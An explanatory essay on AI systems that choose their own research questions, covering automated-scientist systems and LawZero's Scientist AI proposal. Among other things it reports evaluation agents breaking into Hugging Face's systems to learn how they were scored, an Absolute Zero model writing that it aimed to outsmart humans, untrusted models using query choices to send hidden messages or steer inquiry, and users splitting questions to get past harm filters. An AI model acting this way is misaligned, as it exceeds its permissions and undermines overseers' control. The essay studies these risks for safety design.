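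Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool. An agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It also concerns only performance. An agent's extra options include harmful ones, and the proof gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid them.

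Many of the choices on Gwern's list are fairly harmless, such as which training images to study. A system could make all of those choices without being able to search the web or order a chemical. Language models also gained much of their ability by predicting text they had no part in choosing. So the argument is a good reason to let models make some choices, but it doesn't show that they need to make all of them. Gwern quotes Bostrom's statement in *Superintelligence* that the protocol for which questions people ask an oracle, and in what order, "could be of great significance".

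### Twenty questions instead of a million

Suppose researchers want to find a material's melting point on a scale with 1,048,576 positions, and they can ask only whether it is above a chosen position k. If they choose each question after hearing the last answer, they can start with k = 524,288 and halve the remaining range each time. They need 20 questions, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

A fixed list needs 1,048,575 questions, one for every k except the last. If the list left out k = 500, no answer could distinguish position 500 from position 501. Gwern cites a general form of this result from a 2010 survey by Settles. On a simple problem of this kind, a learner that can choose its examples needs roughly log(1/ε) of them to reach an error of ε, while one that can't needs roughly 1/ε.

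This saves an enormous number of questions without requiring a model with any discretion. Anyone can publish the rule "ask about the middle of the remaining range" before the search begins, and the rule then determines every question. The 20 answers allow 2²⁰ transcripts, one for each position. If a model could instead choose any k for each question after the first, there would be about 2²⁰ × (2²⁰)¹⁹ = 2⁴⁰⁰ possible transcripts. The extra 380 bits would give an untrusted model a lot of room to send messages or steer the search, but they couldn't reduce the number of questions needed in the worst case below 20.

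The saving also depends on the kind of question allowed. If researchers could ask "Is the third binary digit of the position a 1?", a fixed list of 20 questions would be enough. Most experiments can't answer questions like that. Heating a sample to a given temperature, for example, shows only whether it melts at that temperature.

Discretion helps when the model has relevant information that the rule leaves out. Suppose the model has good evidence for a 50% chance that the melting point lies within a particular block of 1,024 positions. Checking that block takes two questions and searching it takes ten more, for a total of 12 if the guess is right and at most 22 if it is wrong. The average is then at most 17 questions instead of 20. Researchers could keep this modest gain and still follow the published rule if they asked the model for its guess beforehand.

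The case for discretion is stronger when the possible answers don't lie on a scale that can be divided. Nobody can list every possible explanation of a disease in order and start in the middle, so somebody has to judge what to test. Even so, the model may not need a free choice. Gwern mentions a result that picking the better of two queues greatly reduces the longest expected delay compared with picking one at random, while having three or more to choose from reduces it only a little more. Research questions aren't queues, but the result makes it worth testing how much a model gains from choosing between two approved experiments, since each choice would convey only one bit of information.

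### Automated scientists

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, from the company Edison Scientific, that gives the model a wide choice of questions. A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset, and Kosmos then works in cycles. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, each a literature search or a data analysis, and adds summaries of the results to a shared record called a world model. It uses that record to propose the next cycle's tasks. When it judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. The scientist controls the topic, but Kosmos chooses the questions and decides when to stop, within a 12-hour limit.

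*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a more limited system. A scientist again sets the objective, and AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. People then decide which hypotheses to test in a laboratory.

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, had less choice of topic. In December 2025, its developers gave it 700 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. One component proposed a solution, a second looked for errors and a third made revisions.

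| System | Who set the goal | Who chose the hypotheses or methods | Work between human decisions | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosmos | A scientist | Kosmos | About 200 agent runs, in up to 20 cycles | 79.4% of 102 statements accurate |
| Co-Scientist | A scientist | The system proposed and ranked them | As many rounds as the computing budget allowed | Some leukaemia drug candidates worked in laboratory tests |
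| Aletheia | Its developers | Aletheia | Repeated until the checker accepted or a limit was reached | 6.5% of 200 answers useful |

The Kosmos figure combines kinds of statement that differed widely in accuracy. Expert scientists checked statements from three reports and found that 85.5% of those based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82.1% of those based on the literature and 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. These percentages are consistent with 11 of 19 interpretations being accurate, so the true rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. But interpretations are what a scientist most wants from a research report, and they probably also influence what a system like Kosmos investigates next.

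One published run shows how this can go wrong. Scientists gave Kosmos measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice and asked which changes might explain why cooling protects the brain from injury. Kosmos found that the cooled brains seemed to be recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which matched the scientists' own unpublished finding. It then went beyond their analysis by asking whether the brains were instead making new building blocks from scratch, and concluded that they weren't. The question was sensible, but the data couldn't answer it, because the dataset recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Mitchener and colleagues point out this problem themselves. A person reviewing the proposed tasks might have caught it before Kosmos drew any conclusion.

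Such a review needn't be very slow. Spending 15 minutes on each of 20 cycles would take five hours, whereas spending 15 minutes on each of the roughly 200 tasks in a run would take 50 hours and remove most of the benefit of a 12-hour system. The research groups who worked with Kosmos estimated that a 20-cycle run did about six months of their own work, so five hours of review seems worthwhile if it catches even one or two bad lines of inquiry. But 15 minutes allows only a quick look at ten tasks, and a tired reviewer might approve everything.

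Laboratory tests guard against false hypotheses from Co-Scientist, but good hypotheses go untested if its tournament ranks them too low. The leukaemia results show that some of its suggestions were useful, but we can't infer from a few successes how often it is right. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people may treat a hypothesis as a scientific discovery when it is only ready for an experiment.

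Aletheia's results were the weakest of the three. Of the 200 answers its developers could clearly assess, 137 were wrong, 13 were useful, and 50 were neither. Its successor has done far better.

### A mathematician chooses the next problem

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that they came from Cogentic, a team of AI agents that ran on an internal version of Gemini 4 and was guided by Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University.

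Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. An object called the class group measures the failure. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted various averages for these groups. Cogentic proved one of their predictions, that the average number of elements whose fifth power is 1 is exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields.

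*谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Cogentic first improved a 26-year-old bound on the average, then proved that the average was finite. The research team pushed it to look for the exact value, and it found a proof. Only then, by this account, had Pagano understood enough of the argument to see the main idea. Pagano turned that idea into a general method for any odd prime, not only five, and gave it back to the agents with further problems to try.

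That second round led to a new proof of a classic 1971 theorem. It also produced the second paper, which implies that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by three. A separate system, Aletheia 2, used the same idea to improve a bound for the prime seven.

Pagano made few of the choices within the first proof but made an important one between proofs, using something learned from the answer to choose the next questions. With Kosmos, the scientist instead sets the objective once and then waits for the reports.

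Cogentic can also work without human guidance. A week earlier, Google had posted a paper in which the same agents presented a proof that, if correct, improves a 1992 guarantee on how long it takes to factor a whole number. No human was involved after the first prompt, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Working this way is unusually safe in mathematics because a computer can check a finished proof line by line, whereas Kosmos has no such check on its interpretations. The agents may waste effort on a poor question, but the checker will reject any proof of a false theorem.

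Cogentic also has a restriction that would suit other research systems. According to 新智元, the agent that divides up the work is told not to hold mathematical opinions, guess the answer or favour one approach, and it only assigns effort and looks for directions that the others have neglected. The model may still have leanings, because this is only an instruction, but the restriction removes an obvious reason to steer the inquiry.

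### Famous problems as benchmarks

People, too, can choose poor questions for an AI. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected to how AI companies choose problems. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which the medallist Terence Tao posted, accepts that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the declaration came three days after OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, using thousands of agents.

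The medallists say that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it required new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. A company that uses the same problem as a benchmark needs only a proof. The medallists add that years of training have traditionally taught people to ask new questions as well as answer old ones, and that this may be lost if machines supply the answers directly.

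Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that these objections would become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says what counts as understanding has always changed. Some proofs by people already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb, and interpreting what an AI produces may likewise take many people.

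Pagano's work partly supports both sides. Cogentic found the proof first and a mathematician understood it afterwards, as Nguyen would expect. But the general method came from Pagano's effort to understand the proof, and a company that cared only about solving the problem could have stopped before that. The medallists' point also applies to a model that chooses its own problems. If the model earns a reward for each solution, that reward doesn't favour problems that would teach people something.

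### Problems that a model sets for itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that writes its own training problems, which are small exercises about computer programs. In some, the model must work out a program's output from a given input. In others, it must find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

The same model plays two roles. As the proposer, it looks at a few earlier problems and writes a new one that includes a program. A computer then runs the program to check that it works, is safe to run and gives the same result every time. Running it also produces the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one. As the solver, the model attempts the problem and earns a reward if it is right.

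The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, unless the solver always fails, in which case the reward is zero. A problem solved in two out of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, and one solved every time earns zero. This removes the incentive for easy questions that drove Yudkowsky's imaginary oracle.

A model with seven billion parameters gained about ten percentage points on average across programming and mathematics tests, without training on any problems written by people. It did slightly better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. This is good evidence for Gwern's view that a model can learn a lot by choosing its own examples.

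However, the reward measures only difficulty. The proposer earns the most for a problem that the solver can barely manage, whether or not the skill it teaches is useful. While devising a deliberately convoluted program, a version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 model wrote that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The paper calls this an "uh-oh moment" and says that such systems still need oversight.

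The model's strange remark may be only an exaggerated version of its job, which was to write problems that would be hard to solve. One such remark by a small model isn't evidence of a hidden plan. But the computer checked only the programs, not the reasoning behind them, so the training couldn't discourage such thoughts. The exercises ran inside a closed program, where a badly chosen problem can't do much harm.

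### When finding the answer requires action

A person can get an answer from a question-answering AI just by asking, but answering a scientific question often requires an action, such as giving an animal a drug. In those cases, a system that chooses the question also chooses the action.

Suppose the 1,048,576 positions in the threshold search are doses of a drug, and researchers want the lowest dose that harms an animal. Each question is a test on a new animal. Halving the range is still fastest, but it starts with a middle dose, and about half of its tests will do harm. Starting at the lowest dose and going up one step at a time harms only one animal, but could take more than a million tests. A compromise is to go up in steps of 1,024 until a dose does harm, then go up one step at a time from the last safe dose.

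| Question policy | Most tests needed | Most animals harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the range | 20 | 20 |
| Steps of 1,024, then single steps | 2,046 | 2 |
| Single steps from the lowest dose | 1,048,575 | 1 |

All three policies find the same dose. A model rewarded for finding it in as few tests as possible would choose the first policy, and someone reading a record of its answers would find nothing wrong. To get a different policy, researchers have to penalize the harm in the model's reward or choose the policy themselves.

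A model may also pursue a question that nobody wanted it to pursue. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a security evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than by wanting to steal the answers. Working out the scoring was not part of their task, but it would help any agent trying to get a good score, and they had to act outside the test to do it. Restricting what such a system may report would not have prevented this, because the harm came from the search. A designer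 can avoid the problem by not letting the system seek new evidence, as the Scientist AI proposal does, but then somebody else has to choose the experiments.

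## Scientist AI: separating the part that raises questions from the part that answers

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, without seeking new evidence or pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The researchers hoped it would speed up human research, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people build more capable AI safely. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI.

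*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), a later overview from LawZero, divides the system into an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses, explanations and questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version and calls these parts the Predictor and the Explainer. It also adds a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the other parts and decides what to release.

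### How the two parts produce an answer

Much of the text on which AI systems train is false or self-serving, so LawZero would label that text before training. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true. Only measurements, program outputs and proofs would be entered as plain facts. For each recorded claim, the generator must include "this claim is true" among the possible explanations for why somebody made it. The estimator then has to learn how likely the claim is to be true, as well as what people say.

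The estimator can answer a question directly, or it can use statements that the generator proposes. Suppose a health agency asks whether a drug will help people with a lung disease, and the generator proposes "The drug blocks the enzyme that causes the inflammation." The estimator gives this statement a 70% probability of being true. It also gives the drug a 60% chance of helping if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The drug's overall chance of helping is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. With many statements, there are too many combinations of true and false to add up, so the system averages over a random sample of them. It can also show the statements to the user as an explanation.

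Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality only of the estimator. They say the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. This lets developers concentrate on making one narrow component neutral while the other explores ideas freely. They compare the arrangement to a court that judges the charges police bring, and to prover and verifier systems.

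### Training without feedback about consequences

The estimator's neutrality is supposed to come from consequence invariance, which means that nothing in its training depends on what its answers would cause. It starts as a random network and trains on a fixed dataset. Its score depends only on how close its probabilities are to those supported by the data and a broad set of starting assumptions. Developers must not reward it for good outcomes, or even choose between two trained versions by comparing their errors after release. Bengio (2025) explained in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that training on errors made after release would give the system an incentive to bias its predictions so that engineers gave it more computing power.

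The estimator can still predict what its answers would cause, but training never favours one result over another. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a position on a line that moves one step left or right at a time, with odds that depend on the published prediction. A predictor that steered the position to +5 would push right at both +3 and −3. Consequence invariance rules this out because left and right are mirror images before the predictions begin, so a push to the right at +3 requires an equal push to the left at −3. It doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which stays the same when left and right are swapped. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper leaves open.

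Training could also produce a dangerous estimator by accident. Under the paper's main theorem, the chance of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R might be tiny with a system that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 users, the system might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the example is meant only to give a sense of scale. But a single flaw, such as underrating harms that build up slowly, could produce all 10,000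 errors, and R might then be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

### When several answers would come true

Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggested avoiding self-fulfilling predictions by asking about an imagined world that the AI doesn't affect, an approach similar to a counterfactual oracle. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this is the wrong world to ask about, because people who ask a question know they will read the answer.

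The formal version of Scientist AI instead looks for an answer that will still be right after people read it, and there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. An answer of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate once the system announced it, so choosing among them helps determine whether the company succeeds.

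Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig warns that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to pick an answer, and proposes using a mathematical rule to determine a set of values to report. One version of the rule gives the founder a range from 10% to 90%. Another gives only 10% to 40%, because without an answer she would start at 40% and drift downwards. Designers still have to choose a version, but they do so before anyone asks a question.

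### Two theories and no experiment

Suppose two theories, A and B, fit all past observations equally well. Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI would average over them and have "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world". If A predicts that 80% of patients will recover and B predicts 20%, the system gives the next patient a 50% chance of recovery. The results of a ten-patient trial would favour the correct theory about 97% of the time, but the system wouldn't set out to run the trial.

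This gives up much of the advantage that Gwern expects from a system that chooses what to learn next. In his talk, Bengio compared Scientist AI to a theoretical scientist who tries to understand existing data, but said people could later use it to plan experiments. The 2025 proposal also says Scientist AI's predictions can be turned into experimental designs.

A simple method would be to ask what each theory predicts for every experiment on a list. Before one more patient is treated, there is one bit of uncertainty about the result, because the patient is as likely to recover as not. Someone who knew which theory was correct would still face 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so treating the patient provides 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the theories. An experiment for which both theories predict the same result provides none. A short program could rank the experiments by how much information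 they would provide, and a person could reject any dangerous ones.

Science mainly loses speed and initiative. Somebody has to notice that the theories disagree, write the list, approve an experiment and supply the results. Automating all these steps would bring back the agent that LawZero wants to avoid. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continually telling it what happened.

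### Limits on users' questions

A system with no goals can still help a user with bad goals, so LawZero expects to restrict access. Fornasiere and colleagues think two rules may be enough for a safe public version. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form used only for known information in the training data, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave. For example, they couldn't ask what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. Another copy of Scientist AI would filter out such questions and any others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

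In fact mode, the question is whether a statement is true, not what a person would say about it. The rule about agents stops users from getting a harmful plan by asking for a prediction of somebody's behaviour. But the rule's limits are hard to set. One of the overview's sample questions is whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, and the answer depends on how companies and drivers respond. A strict rule would exclude much of economics and public health. Even a strict rule would allow "Which chemical gives the highest yield?", so the harm filter would have to catch that question.

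The formal version of the filter compares the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds the answer. It measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 1.5%, the log-odds of harm would rise by 0.41, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would block the answer. People must define "harm" and set the threshold, which Bengio calls a social choice.

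The same kind of model estimates both the answer and its danger, so a risk that the model underestimates could get past the filter. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the model's assessments with controls that are at least partly independent.

A user could also split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The filter can take earlier questions into account, but small increases in risk may still add up. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds by just under 0.1, and the increases add together, a risk of 0.1% becomes nearly 13%. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers could combine in this way and say that designers must check or assume that the total risk stays acceptable.

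### Honest answers to selected questions

In the stopping model, a committee chair changes a decision using only honest answers. A biased generator might do something similar by choosing which of the estimator's honest answers people see. This objection is an inference from the economic models, and nobody has demonstrated the problem in Scientist AI.

The design has a good defence for a single factual question, because the generator's choice of statements doesn't change the answer, apart from sampling error, if the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Unlike the chair's questions, which bring in new evidence, the generator's statements only draw on what the estimator has already learned. Suppose the generator had instead proposed "Enough of the drug reaches the lungs", to which the estimator gives a 50% probability. If the drug has an 80% chance of helping when this is true and 10% when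 it is false, the answer is again 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%.

A real estimator won't be perfectly consistent. If it gave the second statement a probability of 60%, the answer would be 52%. An agency that approves any drug with at least a 50% chance of helping would then approve or reject the drug depending on which statement the generator proposed. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that earlier research found language models breaking even simpler rules of probability. Scientist AI should do better because its training would penalise inconsistencies, but a generator could still influence decisions if only a few remained near an important threshold.

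The objection is more serious when people need a list of considerations or candidates. If a generator proposes five compounds out of thousands, the estimator can assess those five accurately without revealing that a better one is missing. Similarly, the city council could get accurate estimates about its night bus and never hear about the night-shift workers. The overview's comparison with a court has the same weakness, since an impartial court can't try people the police choose not to charge.

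The main reply in LawZero's texts is that the generator's proposals have no effect without the estimator's approval. The estimator can block a false or dangerous proposal, but it can't supply a missing one. Training also helps. The generator's statements have to improve the estimator's predictions, so leaving out important causes should lower the score. However, a fact can matter a great deal to a decision without improving a prediction. For example, knowing about the night-shift workers' extra fares wouldn't help the council predict how long people will wait for a taxi.

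The scaffold provides another safeguard, because any selection it makes must follow audited criteria. For example, it could be required to show every hypothesis above a certain probability, which would prevent it from leaving out unwelcome ones, though it would still depend on the generator to propose them. Users could also ask the estimator directly about what the list leaves out. The council could ask how likely it is that some group of passengers would lose more than $500 a year, which is a factual question even if nobody has identified the group.

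A generator that searched for the estimator's mistakes would cause a different problem. The formal argument for accuracy covers the questions people are likely to ask, but allows for the estimator to be overconfident on rare ones. If it is overconfident on one question in a million, a generator that tried ten million would find about ten such questions. The paper doesn't analyse deliberately misleading questions.

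### Can relabelling turn a classifier into an agent?

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained to fit its data has none. The 2025 proposal used the same example, and in a public discussion a critic pointed out that one could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If people then play the moves it rates highest, the classifier becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed.

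A respondent from the authors' side, giving a personal view and not Bengio's, said the important difference lies in training. Training selects an agent's outputs for the outcomes they cause, so they depend on how people will respond, whereas it selects an oracle's outputs for something like truth, whatever people do next. The respondent accepted that somebody could make an agent by connecting an oracle to the world in a loop, but said the option not to do so is valuable. The critic agreed that the proposal would make agency less likely, but expected most of its safeguards to fail with superhuman systems.

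In the chess example, the goal would lie in the program that asks the questions and acts on the answers. A short program could have the classifier rate every legal move, then play the best one. Changing one line would make it play the worst one, with the same classifier. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the estimator isn't, and they want any agency to be in the scaffold, the code around the estimator, where people can audit it. Such code is much easier to inspect than a neural network. But they also allow the scaffold to call an untrusted AI agent, and people can't read that agent's goals from the code.

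### Evidence so far

LawZero had apparently published no experimental results for Scientist AI by early December 2026. The formal paper leaves the testing of its main assumptions to future work, and sets requirements for labelling the training data without providing a finished method. It does describe how researchers could test its claim that dangerous predictors are rare, by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

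Larger experiments are now more feasible. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. In September, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI's first job will be to estimate whether another AI system's actions could cause harm and to block the risky ones. That job uses almost the same question every time, so it would reveal little about whether a generator can mislead people by selecting questions. To test that, researchers could pair one estimator with several generators, give each generator a different bias, and compare the conclusions readers reach.
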